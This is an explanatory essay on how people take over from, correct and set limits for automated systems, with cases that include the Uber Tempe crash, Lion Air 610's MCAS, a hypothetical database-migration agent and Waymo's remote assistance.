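$$\frac{d\,\text{TTC}}{dt} = -1 + \frac{s\,b}{c^2}$$

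With a gap of 40 metres and a closing speed of 10 m/s, the time to collision starts to rise only once the braking deceleration $b$ exceeds 2.5 m/s². Steady braking at just over 1.25 m/s² would still prevent the crash, although the time to collision would keep falling for a while.

Even so, the recordings show that a takeover doesn't end when the human has control. Wang and Zhou estimate that about a quarter of these closing conflicts were still unresolved five seconds after disengagement. A time budget that covers only the first input would end before those conflicts were resolved.

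### The argument for a human backup

Companies and regulators often rely on a human to make an imperfect system safe enough to use. For example, UN Regulation 171, on driver assistance, accepts that the assistance may not always follow traffic rules, and the driver's continued involvement "is deemed to compensate for this" (EUR-Lex text). The reasoning is that a system's error will do no harm because the person will notice it, understand what to do, have time to act, and act better than the system would have.

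All four have to hold on the same occasion, so the chance that a human catches an error is a product:

$$p = p_{\text{notice}} \times p_{\text{understand}} \times p_{\text{time}} \times p_{\text{act}}$$

Each factor is the chance that its premise holds given that the earlier ones do. If each were 90%, a made-up figure, the human would catch only 66% of errors. That could still be a large improvement, but a backup that misses about a third of errors can't make a system safe if its errors are frequent.

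On the night of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed Elaine Herzberg as she pushed a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted a Volvo with its own automated driving system and put one operator behind the wheel to take over if necessary. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last seconds before the crash from the car's data and an inward-facing camera. The car was travelling at about 44 miles per hour (71 km/h).

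| Seconds before impact | Event |
|---|---|
| About 6 | The operator looks down |
| 5.6 | Radar detects Herzberg, and the system classifies her as a vehicle |
| 5.2 to 2.7 | The classification switches between "vehicle" and "other" |
| 2.6 | The system classifies her as a bicycle, not in the car's path |
| 1.5 | The system sees an object partly in its path and plans to steer around it |
| 1.2 | The object is fully in the path, and the system begins a one-second delay before reacting |
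| About 1 | The operator looks up |
| 0.2 | The delay ends, the car begins to slow gently and sounds an alert |
| 0.02 | The operator takes the steering wheel |

The operator began braking 0.7 seconds after the impact.

The first premise failed most plainly. The operator had been looking away from the road repeatedly during the trip, and the NTSB found that the operator's mobile phone was the distraction. Uber had made this kind of failure more likely. It had cut the number of people in each car from two to one a few months earlier, and although it had video of its operators, managers rarely reviewed it. (How people lose attention and skill while supervising a machine is a subject of its own.)

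Even an attentive operator might have seen Herzberg without knowing that the car wouldn't brake for her. Uber's system discarded an object's tracking history whenever it reclassified the object, so it kept failing to predict where Herzberg was going. Its designers also hadn't allowed for pedestrians crossing outside a crosswalk. From the driver's seat, the only visible sign of the error was that the car didn't slow down.

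How much time the operator had depends on how willing they were to overrule a system that might have been about to do the right thing. To stop before reaching Herzberg, the car had to start braking about 1.2 seconds before the impact if it braked hard, at 8 m/s², or about 2.5 seconds before if it braked more gently, at 4 m/s². An operator who waited to see whether the car would brake gently would therefore have had about 1.3 seconds to realise that it wouldn't and take over, well under the average takeover time in the research. An operator who braked on seeing Herzberg would have had longer, which is consistent with the NTSB's conclusion that an attentive operator would probably have had time to avoid the crash or make it less severe.

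The alert came one second after the last moment at which hard braking would have stopped the car in time. Two design decisions by Uber's engineers had left the operator to handle the emergency. They had added the one-second delay because the system raised false alarms, and they didn't want the car to brake violently for nothing. They had also designed the car not to brake at full strength when that could no longer prevent a collision, even though it could have reduced the speed of impact.

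The fourth premise compares the human with the system, but the result depends on which system is meant. The Volvo came with automatic emergency braking, which was switched off whenever Uber's software was driving. Volvo later simulated the crash in 20 variations with its braking system switched on. The car avoided the collision in 17 of them and hit the pedestrian at under 10 miles per hour in the other three. A human backup may well be better than no backup but worse than the braking system the car already had.

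One crash can't show how often human backups fail, particularly since successful interventions don't produce accident reports. But the Tempe crash is evidence against treating the four premises as separate safeguards. Uber relied on its operators to cover the system's weaknesses, so it had less reason to give the car strong emergency braking or an early alert. This left little else to prevent a crash when the operator looked down. UN Regulation 171 warns of a related problem, that drivers supervise a system less as it improves. They then become less likely to notice an error as errors become rarer.

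### When nobody responds

A car can be designed to bring itself to a safe stop if the driver never responds to a takeover request, so that the lack of response is only an inconvenience. UN Regulation 157, in force since January 2021, covers automated lane keeping, which at first meant driving in motorway traffic at up to 60 km/h. The text that MarkLines reproduces requires the car to stop if the driver doesn't respond properly to a "transition demand", the regulation's term for a takeover request. Any screen the driver has been using for something other than driving must switch off as soon as the demand begins.

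Under the regulation, if the driver doesn't take over, the car starts a "minimum risk manoeuvre" no earlier than ten seconds after the demand began. The car must keep driving for at least those ten seconds, though people often mistake them for the driver's deadline. It may slow down in the meantime, and must warn more insistently within four seconds. During the manoeuvre, the car aims to brake at no more than 4 m/s² and turns on its hazard lights. The manoeuvre can begin sooner if the car or the driving system has a severe fault.

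When a collision is imminent, the regulation requires the car to brake or steer without waiting for the driver. The third premise is therefore not needed in the emergencies where it is weakest.

GlobalAutoRegs' *UN R157* records that amendments in force since January 2023 raised the maximum speed to 130 km/h and added rules for changing lanes. At that speed, a car that doesn't slow down covers 360 metres during the ten seconds and then needs another 160 metres to stop at 4 m/s². It therefore needs either more than half a kilometre of warning or the ability to deal with whatever it meets on the way.

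In June 2026 the UN's forum on vehicle rules approved a broader framework for automated driving, consisting of UN Regulation 185 and a parallel global regulation. Regulation 185 can't come into force before the end of January 2027, because a formal notice from the United Nations (2026) dated 30 July gives governments six months to object. UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* had reported that the framework would take effect in roughly a month, which was too early, at least for Regulation 185.

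The new rules distinguish driving features that rely on a "fallback user", a person who must be ready to take over, from features that don't. According to GlobalAutoRegs' *Information on the amendments introduced in the draft a new United Nations* (2026), Japan's representative explained that the rules rely more on the manufacturer's safety management, its documented argument that the car is safe, and monitoring after sale than on strict pass/fail tests. Proposals to amend the handover rules refer to the "time available for transition" without giving a number of seconds.

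Research on takeover times supports this flexibility, since no single number suits every driver and road. But a manufacturer's argument that its drivers have enough time is much harder for an inspector to check than a ten-second rule, which only takes a stopwatch. Consumer Reports (2026), the American consumer organisation, objected on similar grounds to the draft global regulation's benchmark of a "competent and careful human driver", calling it insufficient without objective criteria. It also asked that crash reports record whether the car had requested a takeover or begun a safe stop, along with how far such cars drive. Those figures would let outsiders estimate how often the human backup works.

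The rules for handovers are still unsettled. The same countries that proposed a gradual transfer of control want a car that relies on a fallback user to go straight to a safe stop when there isn't enough time for a handover. They also want the car to cancel a handover if time runs out and the person isn't suitably engaged. Under their definition, a suitably engaged person is in a position to reach the controls, is looking at the relevant parts of the scene and has responded appropriately. These proposals are not yet law, and the working group due to consider them meets on 7 December 2026. China, however, has a new mandatory standard, summarised in papers before GRVA, that requires a level 3 car to perform a minimum risk manoeuvre if the user fails to take over. It applies to new models from July 2027.

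A car can still be in danger after it has stopped. Under draft guidance on the UN rules, described in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, the car should end up stationary with the parking brake on, but the guidance doesn't prescribe how it gets there. It may stop on the hard shoulder or in its own lane, and a car stopped in a motorway lane at night is an obstacle other drivers have to avoid, much like a stationary lorry. SAE's *ADS guidance and interpretation* (2026) argues that a car should aim for a safe place to stop whether or not it relies on a fallback user. Some cars can also request help from remote staff, who usually give advice while the car continues to drive itself.

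### Taking over from a paused agent

Now suppose that the database agent stops halfway through its migration and asks the engineer to take over. It has copied 37 of 60 tables and part of the 38th. To speed up the copying, it turned off the check that every order belongs to an existing customer. It also started a background job that is still running.

The five stages are the same, but the third takes up almost all the time. The engineer doesn't have to start immediately, and an hour spent reading the log usually does no harm. The danger is giving the first command too soon. If the engineer sees that table 38 is incomplete and runs the copy command again, some rows may end up in the table twice. If the engineer finishes the other tables without knowing about the checks, the new database will accept orders from customers who don't exist, and nobody may notice for weeks. A short takeover time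 would therefore be a bad sign here, even though it is sometimes a good one in a car.

It is also less clear who is in control than in a car, which is still steering while the driver looks up from the screen. While the engineer reads the log, neither the agent nor the engineer is choosing actions, but the background job continues to write to the new server. A pause button that stops only the agent leaves that job running with nobody in charge. A safe stop would end the job too, or at least list it. Databases can also group commands into a transaction, which either completes or changes nothing, so that a pause doesn't leave a table half copied.

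Time is the easiest of the four premises to satisfy in this case, and understanding is the hardest. It is safer for an engineer who is catching up to look at the servers, count the rows, and list the running jobs and changed settings before reading the agent's own account of what it did. That account may rest on a mistake made early in the run, as in the experiments by Shen and colleagues, and an engineer who relies on it may adopt the same mistake.

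Unlike a driver, the engineer can delete the agent's work and start again if there is a saved copy of the new server from before the migration. This may take less time than finding out what state the agent left the server in. With 37 good tables and one bad one, finishing by hand is probably quicker than starting again, unless the engineer can't tell which tables are good.

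## Correcting single actions while the system keeps control

Correcting one of an agent's actions takes little work because the person only has to judge that action. If an agent running a migration is about to copy the orders table into a test database, an engineer can change the destination and let it continue without reading the rest of the log. To take over the half-finished migration, the engineer would have to find out everything the agent has done. After a correction, though, the result still depends on what the agent does next.

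After a correction, the system still chooses the next action, whereas in a takeover, even a very short one, the person chooses it. A new instruction reaches further than a correction. "Copy this table to the live server" changes one command, while "copy all customer tables to the live server" changes every later command it applies to. People don't fully control whether they are giving a correction or an instruction. If an engineer edits one destination and the agent then changes the next twenty to match, the edit has worked as an instruction, even if the engineer meant to change only one destination.

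### Blocking, editing and nudging

Blocking an action takes the least knowledge, because the person only has to see that the action is wrong. The system then has to choose another action, which may be no better. An agent blocked from deleting a table to free up disk space may delete the backups instead.

Editing an action also requires the person to know what the right one would be. In Herrmann's example, a stock-control system reorders goods by itself, and someone reviews an order and adjusts its quantity or timing before it goes out.

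A nudge changes an action through physical contact or through what the system senses. In Herrmann's parking example, the driver could stand between the car and the tree, so the sensors detect an obstacle and the car changes direction sooner. The car still does all the steering. A person can also push a moving robot arm to one side, and the arm's controller must yield or resist. *Blending Primitive Policies in Shared Control for Assisted Teleoperation* (2022) describes a method that keeps the forces between robot and operator small and lets the robot switch from following to leading, depending on how much the two disagree.

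### Blending two commands

Some machines combine a human command with their own at every step, so the person is correcting them continuously. The usual method is a weighted sum:

$$u = \alpha\,u_h + (1-\alpha)\,u_r$$

Here $u_h$ is the human's command, $u_r$ is the robot's, and $\alpha$ is a number between 0 and 1 that sets the human's share. At $\alpha = 1$ the human has taken over, and at $\alpha = 0$ the human's command has no effect. *Natural Gradient Shared Control* (2020) treats switching control back and forth as the special case in which $\alpha$ jumps between 0 and 1. *Assistive Planning in Complex, Dynamic Environments* (2015) calls this way of combining the commands the de facto standard in research on planning paths under shared control.

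The weight can be constant. *VFH+ based shared control for remotely operated mobile robots* (2020) describes a robot that gives equal weight to the operator's joypad and to an obstacle-avoidance program, a split the researchers chose by rule of thumb. Other designers divide the directions of motion between human and robot, or give the robot more weight as it becomes more confident about where the operator wants to go. *Learning to Arbitrate Human and Robot Control using Disagreement between Sub-Policies* (2021) points out that with confidence-based weighting, users often lose control authority when the robot's confidence is high. This rule therefore gives the person the least influence when the robot is confident and wrong, which is when a correction matters most.

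Averaging can also produce a command that is worse than either of the originals. Suppose a round robot 0.6 metres wide is driving towards a round pillar 1 metre wide, whose centre is 4 metres ahead. To get past, the robot's path has to miss the centre of the pillar by at least 0.8 metres. The operator steers 15 degrees to the left and the robot's own planner steers 15 degrees to the right. Either course would miss the centre by $4\sin 15° \approx 1.04$ metres, which is enough. With equal weights, the blended course is

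$$0.5 \times 15° + 0.5 \times (-15°) = 0°$$

and the robot drives straight into the pillar. Giving the operator 70% of the weight turns the robot only 6 degrees to the left, which misses the centre by 0.42 metres, so it still hits. On these figures, any weight between about 0.12 and 0.88 leads to a collision if both commands stay the same. In practice the operator and the planner would both steer again at the next step, but that only helps if one of them gives way.

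Trautman (2016), in *Generalized Shared Control versus Classical Shared Control*, reports a proof that linear blending can turn two safe commands into a collision in this way, and warns that such collisions can be hard to predict. This happens because the formula keeps only one plan each for the operator and the robot. Trautman's alternative considers several possible routes for each and picks the most probable combination. It can therefore choose left or right instead of averaging the two and steering toward the middle.

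A simpler repair is to add a guard that ignores any human command that looks unsafe. This works well when a driver looks up from a phone, wrongly believes the car is about to crash and jerks the wheel. It works badly in another of Trautman's examples, in which a crowd stands between a robot and a service lift. The operator hears that the crowd's own lift is coming, realizes the hallway is about to clear and sends the robot straight ahead. The guard detects people in the path, discards the command and steers the robot to the edge of the hallway, where the crowd traps it as people board. The guard can't tell whether the person overriding the machine has information the machine lacks. Trautman invented a competing method, and these examples are illustrations rather than test results, but the arithmetic of the pillar doesn't depend on them.

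### Delay and the move-and-wait strategy

A correction that was right when the person made it can be wrong by the time it reaches the system. Trautman describes an operator who notices a gap between obstacles closing and steers a remote robot to the right. The command arrives a second late, so the blending formula gives it little weight. The robot keeps heading for the gap until its own sensors detect the obstacles moving, and it then has to swerve.

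Ferrell (1965), in *Remote manipulation with transmission delay*, studied what people do when they control a mechanical hand and see its movements only after a delay. Most operators adopted the same strategy without being told to. They made a short movement, waited until they could see its result, and moved again. They did this so consistently that Ferrell could predict how long a task would take under delay from measurements without any. In its simplest form, the relation is

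$$T_\tau \approx T_0 + N\tau$$

where $T_0$ is the time the task takes with no delay, $\tau$ is the delay and $N$ is the number of times the operator has to wait. A task that takes 12 seconds and needs six waits would take 33 seconds with a delay of 3.5 seconds.

Ferrell's device could only move in two directions and grasp. Black (1970), in *Factorial Study of Remote Manipulation with Transmission Time Delay*, repeated the work at MIT with an arm that copied the full range of motion of the operator's own arm and hand. Black produced a 3.5-second delay by recording the scene on one video recorder and playing the same tape back on a second recorder, 26 inches further along the tape. Three people stacked blocks, moved a peg from one hole to another and placed a plate over a peg. Completion time again rose in proportion to the number of waits. The final positioning of the object took a larger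 share of the total time than it did without delay, because precise work needs more small corrections and each one requires a wait.

Waiting to see the effect of each correction is slow, but correcting without waiting can be worse. Suppose a robot is following a painted line across a yard and is 1 metre to the right of it. The operator sees a picture that is two seconds old and, once a second, shifts the robot sideways by the full distance from the line shown on the screen.

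| Time (seconds) | Position on the screen | Correction | True position afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 m right | 1 m left | On the line |
| 1 | 1 m right | 1 m left | 1 m left |
| 2 | 1 m right | 1 m left | 2 m left |
| 3 | On the line | None | 2 m left |
| 4 | 1 m left | 1 m right | 1 m left |
| 5 | 2 m left | 2 m right | 1 m right |
| 6 | 2 m left | 2 m right | 3 m right |
| 7 | 1 m left | 1 m right | 4 m right |

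Every correction is the right size for the picture on the screen, yet the robot ends up four times as far from the line as it started, and the swings keep growing. If $e_t$ is the robot's true distance from the line and $k$ is the fraction of the displayed error that the operator corrects each time, then

$$e_{t+1} = e_t - k\,e_{t-2}$$

The errors shrink towards zero only if $k$ is below about 0.62. An operator who corrected a quarter of the displayed error each time would bring the robot within 15 centimetres of the line after four corrections, and it would stay within that distance. An operator who moved and waited would shift the robot by 1 metre, pause until the picture showed the move, and need no further corrections.

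Move-and-wait works only if the situation stays the same while the person waits. In *Determining the Threshold of Time-Delay for Teleoperation Accuracy and Efficiency*, a study for remote surgery, people guided a robot arm along a set path with delays of up to 2.5 seconds. Participants in the early trials started to move and pause, so the researchers had to set a pace and a time limit to prevent it. In remote driving, the pace depends on traffic. The delay can also change with location, network congestion and weather, according to Ji, van den Boom and colleagues (2024). They add an act-and-wait strategy to the remote operator's control to stabilise it.

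### When corrections keep up

A person can keep a system on course by correcting it only if they see each bad action in time, errors grow more slowly than corrections arrive, and the system doesn't undo the corrections. Seeing the action in time is a matter of the intervention window and the response time, as with a takeover. The comparison of speeds can be written as

$$\frac{c}{T} > r$$

where $c$ is how much error one correction removes, $T$ is the time between corrections and $r$ is how fast the error grows. A software agent can fail this test even if no single command is urgent. If it runs a command every two seconds and the engineer needs ten seconds to read one, the engineer falls 24 commands further behind every minute. The engineer then has to make the agent pause or give up checking every command.

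A system that undoes corrections is more deceptive, because each correction appears to work.

### Lion Air Flight 610

On 29 October 2018 a Boeing 737 MAX crashed into the sea 11 minutes after taking off from Jakarta, killing all 189 people on board. The *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (2019) by KNKT, Indonesia's transport safety committee, reconstructs the flight second by second. The pilots were flying by hand, but an automatic function called MCAS could still lower the nose by tilting the horizontal stabiliser, the small wing at the tail. It was designed to do this when the main wing met the air at too steep an angle. MCAS relied on a single sensor for that angle, which read 21 degrees too high.

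Pilots could use trim switches on the control wheel to stop MCAS and raise the nose. Pressing the switches also reset MCAS, so if the sensor still showed a steep angle five seconds after the pilot let go, MCAS lowered the nose again. The manuals and training didn't mention MCAS.

MCAS worked only with the wing flaps retracted. When it first activated, the captain had the flaps extended again, which disabled it for more than two and a half minutes, although the crew had no way of knowing this. After the crew retracted the flaps, MCAS lowered the nose 21 times in about five minutes, and the crew trimmed it back up each time. In one cycle, MCAS moved the stabiliser for six seconds, and the captain needed eight seconds on the trim switches to reverse this, because the switches moved the stabiliser more slowly than MCAS did when the flaps were retracted.

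The captain then asked the first officer to take over. The table starts at the first officer's reply, "I have control". Lower trim values mean more nose-down, and zero is the limit.

| Seconds after handover | Event | Trim afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | MCAS lowers the nose for 8 seconds | 3.4 (from 5.4) |
| 14 | First officer trims up for 1 second | 3.5 |
| 21 | MCAS for 3 seconds, then 1 second of trim up | 2.9 |
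| 25 | First officer trims up for 4 seconds | 3.4 |
| 33 | MCAS for 8 seconds | 1.3 |
| 42 | First officer trims up for 2 seconds | 1.3 |
| 49 | MCAS for 4 seconds | 0.3 |
| 52 | First officer trims up for 2 seconds | Not given |
| 59 | MCAS activates again, and the recording ends a second later | Not given |

In most cycles, the captain had removed as much error as MCAS added. The first officer removed much less, so the error built up. He was also pulling back on the control column, eventually with a force of 103 pounds (about 47 kilograms). On earlier 737s, pulling back would have stopped the stabiliser from moving nose-down, but Boeing had disabled this safeguard while MCAS was active because it would have prevented MCAS from working.

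Boeing's engineers and test pilots had discussed repeated activations during development and judged them no worse than a single one, because they assumed pilots would trim out each one completely. But if each correction is even slightly too small, the remaining nose-down trim adds up across activations. KNKT calculates that two full activations without any correction would have reached the nose-down limit.

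The crew also had trouble identifying what they were correcting. KNKT found that they reacted to the growing force on the column and not to MCAS itself. A stall warning may have drowned out the sound of the trim wheel turning. The captain didn't tell the first officer how much trimming the aircraft needed, and the first officer had spent most of the flight on the radio and looking through the unreliable airspeed checklist.

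Another crew had faced the same fault on the same aircraft the evening before. After 12 MCAS activations and 3 minutes and 40 seconds, they stopped correcting MCAS and took over its task. They cut power to the stabiliser's motor with two cutout switches, adjusted the trim by hand and landed safely in Jakarta. KNKT lists two other solutions: trimming long enough each time to undo what MCAS had done, or no longer using the trim switches, so that MCAS would not reset. Short presses of the switches were the worst response because they restarted MCAS without undoing its changes.

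The accident had many causes, including a badly calibrated sensor, a missing alert and an incomplete fault report from the previous crew, so it doesn't show that operators will always fail to control a system that undoes their corrections. The captain's success may even have delayed the discovery of the fault, because a crew has less reason to turn something off when the aircraft stays near its altitude.

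### Working alongside a software agent

Software agents can undo corrections by accident. *When to Hand Off, When to Work Together* first studied ten professional designers using an agent that built web pages on a canvas they could edit at the same time. The agent tracked changes to the canvas without recording who had made them, so it sometimes reverted or misinterpreted a designer's edits. Designers who experienced this stopped intervening while the agent worked, even though they could see where it was going wrong.

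The researchers then built a second agent, CLEO, which separated the designer's changes from its own and updated its plan when an edit conflicted with it. Twelve designers each used CLEO for two tasks on the first day and discussed recordings of their work in interviews on the second. The researchers divided the work into 255 turns, each covering everything the agent did in response to one request. Designers often did several things in a turn, so the shares add up to more than 100%.

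| What the designer did while the agent worked | Share of turns |
|---|---|
| Watched it | 70.2% |
| Left it alone and did something else | 69.4% |
| Worked on the design at the same time | 33.7% |
| Redirected it by voice or gave it a new task | 26.7% |
| Stopped it | 7.1% |

In 29.8% of turns, the designer handed the work over immediately and did nothing else with it. When designers worked at the same time as the agent, their work included corrections, such as adjusting an element the agent was still building. They also did some of the agent's later subtasks or copied half-finished pieces to develop separately.

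Many of these interventions were not responses to errors. Designers intervened in 15.3% of turns because quality had dropped and in 10.6% because the agent had misread the task. They also intervened because they wanted usable results sooner (14.5%), because the work had reached the stage of fine detail (9.8%) or because something the agent made gave them an idea (4.3%). Designers would therefore still have reasons to intervene if the agent made fewer errors.

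Designers edited directly when showing a change was easier than describing it, as with spacing and alignment. They tended to stop the agent when they didn't know how to correct it or thought it couldn't do the task. Some noticed a problem but left it because they were busy and correcting the agent seemed like too much trouble. Designers who didn't yet know what the agent could do often watched to the end without stepping in, even when they saw something they might have corrected.

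CLEO's results don't prove that keeping people's edits makes them intervene more, because the two studies used different people and tasks. The setting also made intervening easy, since the designers could see each change as it appeared and copy any piece before altering it. The study didn't vary the agent's speed, and if an agent finishes a page in two seconds, people can only review the result because they have no time to correct it along the way.

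The same conflict can arise in the database migration. Suppose the engineer changes the destination of one table but the agent's plan still lists the old destination. When the agent checks its work, it looks there, finds no table and makes another copy there. If the engineer corrects this the same way again, the same thing happens. To make the correction last, the engineer has to change the plan as well as the command.

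## Setting goals, plans and limits ahead of time

Longer-horizon input, such as a goal, a plan or a limit, affects steps that the system hasn't taken yet. The person giving it doesn't have to react quickly, or even be present, when the system takes those steps, but they have to decide before they know what situations it will face.

### Goals, plans, answers and limits

Longer-horizon input takes several forms, and an engineer could use all of them in the same database migration.

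| Form | Example | What it can prevent | What it can't prevent |
|---|---|---|---|
| Goal | "Move the database to the new server without losing any orders" | Work towards the wrong result | A harmful way of reaching the right result |
| Approved plan | Copy the tables, compare the row counts, then switch the web shop over | A bad order of steps, or a step the engineer would have refused | Mistakes within a step, and anything the plan leaves out |
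| Answer to a question | "Does anyone still use the old invoices table?" "No" | A wrong guess where the agent was unsure | Mistakes the agent was too confident to ask about |
| Standing limit | The agent's account can't delete tables | The banned action, whenever it comes up | Harm from actions that remain possible |

An answer is the closest of these to a correction, but with an answer the engineer settles a fact and leaves the agent to decide what to do about it. If the answer is wrong, every later step that relies on it may be wrong too.

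A limit can work in two ways. If the engineer writes "delete nothing" in the instructions, the limit is part of $g$, the goals, plans and limits that the agent's policy takes into account. The policy still has to interpret it, and might treat emptying a table as something other than deleting it. If the engineer instead removes the account's permission to delete, the database refuses the command whatever the policy chooses. With $L$ as the set of permitted actions, the database carries out $a_t$ only if

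$$a_t \in L$$

This second kind of limit doesn't depend on the agent's understanding or honesty, but someone has to describe $L$ in terms the database can check. The database can easily check "drop no tables", but not "do nothing that would upset customers".

### How a robotaxi asks for advice

Companies that run driverless vehicles depend on longer-horizon input because nobody is in the driver's seat to take over. When a vehicle is uncertain, it can request information or advice from a remote assistant. In early 2026, seven companies described their arrangements in letters to US Senator Edward Markey. In *Aurora Responses to Request for Information*, Interiano (2026) compares the help for Aurora's driverless trucks to what a dispatcher gives a human driver. If no assistant responds, the truck makes a safe manoeuvre by itself, such as pulling off the freeway.

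Waymo, which is owned by Google's parent company Alphabet, runs the largest of the services discussed here. Its letter to Markey describes how its assistants handle requests from cars. The assistants don't watch the cars continuously. A car sends a request when it meets an ambiguous situation, sometimes even when it could confidently proceed, and the system passes the request to an available assistant with the right certification. The assistant may only have to check whether the car is clean, or may have to provide a path around an obstacle.

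The car keeps driving and working on the question while it waits. Most of the time it resolves the question itself before the assistant replies. If advice does arrive, the car checks it against current conditions and then uses, delays or rejects it. In one of Waymo's examples, an assistant suggested a route and the car held back because a cyclist was about to enter that route. After answering, the assistant returns to a pool and takes the next request, usually from a different car.

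According to Waymo's *Advice, not control* (2026), about 70 assistants were on duty worldwide at any time in February 2026 for a fleet of 3,000 vehicles, or about one for every 43. The median one-way delay was about 150 milliseconds for assistants in the United States and 250 for those abroad.

A question and its answer each cross the connection once, so the round trip takes roughly 0.3 or 0.5 seconds. A car travelling at 30 metres per second covers 9 or 15 metres in that time, which would be a serious problem for someone steering it remotely but matters much less for someone giving advice. Waymo puts the average time from request to answer at "a matter of seconds", so most of it is spent on assigning the request, looking at the scene and replying. The published delays don't include how long a car waits when every assistant is busy.

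Some companies keep a limited form of takeover in reserve. Specially trained Waymo staff can prompt a stopped car to move onto the shoulder at 2 miles per hour, though as of February 2026 the company had never used this tool outside training. Tesla lets its remote staff drive a car at up to 10 miles per hour as a last resort.

### Senator Markey's report

*Remote Back Seat Operators*, published by the Office of Senator Edward J. Markey in March 2026, reports that all seven companies refused to disclose how often assistants intervene. Waymo was the only company with assistants overseas, in the Philippines, and the only one where a substantial share of assistants, about half, had no US driver's licence. Communication delays varied widely between companies, and there was no federal standard for them to meet. Every company said its vehicles would ignore dangerous advice, but Markey's office doubts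 this.

On the first point, Waymo argues that the number of requests is a poor measure of how much its cars need help, because the cars resolve most requests themselves. That is a fair objection to the raw count. But Markey had also asked what proportion of sessions led to human input that changed the vehicle's driving plan. That figure would have avoided this problem, and Waymo withheld it as a trade secret.

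On distance, Markey has the weaker argument. Waymo says the quality of the network matters more than physical distance, and that its two American centres have the same delay despite being more than 1,000 miles apart. The delay from abroad is two thirds higher, as the report replies, but the difference is a tenth of a second each way in a process that takes seconds. The report cites research suggesting that a delay of 300 milliseconds can make remote driving dangerous, and acknowledges that nobody has established a comparable figure for remote assistance.

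Where remote assistants are licensed to drive may matter more than milliseconds of delay, because some questions depend on knowing local traffic law. Waymo requires its overseas assistants to hold a Philippine driving licence and trains them in the road rules of the places where its cars drive. Error rates by assistant location could show whether this works as well as a US licence, but neither Waymo's letter nor Markey's report gives any.

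Markey's office also argues that a car designed to pull over when it loses contact must depend on that contact. The companies see the same behaviour as proof that the car is safe without help. Both can be right, because a car may be able to stop safely on its own but still need help to start driving again.

### The school bus in Austin

NTSB's *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) gives a preliminary account of an incident in Austin, Texas, on 12 January 2026. An empty Waymo car stopped, as the law requires, for a school bus facing the opposite direction that was picking up children with its red lights flashing and two stop arms extended. The car sent remote assistance the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" An assistant in Novi, Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus while the stop arms were still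 out. Five human drivers also passed the bus illegally, and nobody was hurt.

In Austin, the car could have rejected the assistant's answer but didn't. According to Waymo's letter, the car can refuse a suggested path that is unsafe in current conditions. For example, its sensors can detect a cyclist in the path whatever the assistant thinks. In this case, though, the assistant supplied the fact the car was unsure about, rather than a path.

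Suppose the car had put the chance of active signals at 70%, and that assistants answer such questions correctly 98% of the time. (Both figures are made up.) After a "No", the chance that the signals are active falls to

$$\frac{0.7 \times 0.02}{0.7 \times 0.02 + 0.3 \times 0.98} \approx 4.5\%$$

By that reasoning, the car should accept the assistant's advice. A vehicle can reliably reject bad advice only when it has better information than the person advising it, and in those cases it had less need for advice.

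The car could still have stayed where it was. Waiting behind a line for another half minute does little harm, and a 4.5% chance of driving past children who are boarding a bus is high. If the car could move only once that chance fell to 0.1%, one assistant's "No" would not be enough. A second assistant's "No" would lower the chance to about that level if the two made their mistakes independently, but they might not if both were looking at the same unclear picture.

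The incident doesn't support every part of Markey's case. The report raises the questions of whether the assistant held a US licence and whether a slow connection was to blame. But the assistant was in Michigan, not overseas, and the car was standing still, so an ordinary delay of a fraction of a second is unlikely to explain what happened. Neither the NTSB's preliminary account nor Waymo's letter to Markey, sent five weeks after the incident, explains why the assistant answered "No". Markey had asked for every crash, disengagement or near miss to which remote assistance had contributed, but Waymo declined to list any, citing commercial confidentiality.

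Waymo's cars had passed school buses before for a different reason, which the company explained in a recall notice to the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025). The cars had a longstanding rule not to obstruct priority vehicles, including school buses. It had caused no such trouble until a software release in August 2025 changed how the cars predicted what others on the road would do. Some cars that had stopped for a school bus then treated themselves as blocking it and drove on to clear the road. Waymo changed the software in November 2025 so that staying stopped for the bus took priority.

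By January, the cars had a corrected rule for school buses with active signals, but the assistant's answer implied that this bus wasn't one. A limit that the system applies by its own judgement covers only the situations it recognises, and a wrong answer can stop the limit from applying. NHTSA is now examining whether the correction worked. Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026) reports that the agency opened a recall query into 2,895 vehicles on 9 November, and that most of the incidents happened after Waymo said it had finished installing the fix.

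### San Francisco without power

On 20 December 2025, a fire at an electrical substation cut power to about 30% of San Francisco and turned off the traffic lights. Waymo's cars had a rule to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they also sometimes asked an assistant to confirm that it was safe to go. Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025) says the cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a spike in confirmation requests created a backlog and slow replies added to the congestion.

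The SFCTA (2026), San Francisco's county transportation authority, gives a harsher account from a hearing the following March. More than 1,500 Waymo cars stalled at dark intersections or in traffic lanes. People had to retrieve cars by hand in at least 63 cases. Waymo cars delayed an ambulance for 40 minutes and got in the way of firefighters heading to two fires, one of them at the substation.

One assistant for 43 cars may be plenty on a normal day, because the cars' requests for help are mostly unrelated. Suppose each request takes 20 seconds, so 70 assistants can answer 210 a minute. If the fleet sends an average of 100 unrelated requests a minute, random variation will rarely push the number above 130. If a power cut raises the average to 300, the queue grows by 90 requests a minute, and after ten minutes a new request waits more than four minutes. (Only the number of assistants is real,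 and it dates from two months after the actual power cut.) The waiting cars also block other cars, which may then need help too.

At the hearing, Waymo wouldn't give the ratio of assistants to operating vehicles or say when it would have more capacity. The February figures are inconclusive because they cover the whole fleet, including parked cars, and don't show how many assistants were certified to answer questions about dark signals.

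More staff would have shortened the queue, but most of them would have had little to do on other days. They also couldn't have helped a car that had lost its connection, and Axios' *Power outage shows the robotaxi risk in emergencies* (2025) notes that the power cut knocked out cellular networks. Waymo chose to reduce the number of confirmation requests, which it had introduced as a precaution when its fleet was small. After the power cut, it began sending cars information about regional outages so that they could cross dark intersections more decisively. This replaces thousands of separate answers with one instruction to the whole fleet. But it also removes a human check from each of those crossings, and if the instruction is wrong, every car will make the same mistake.

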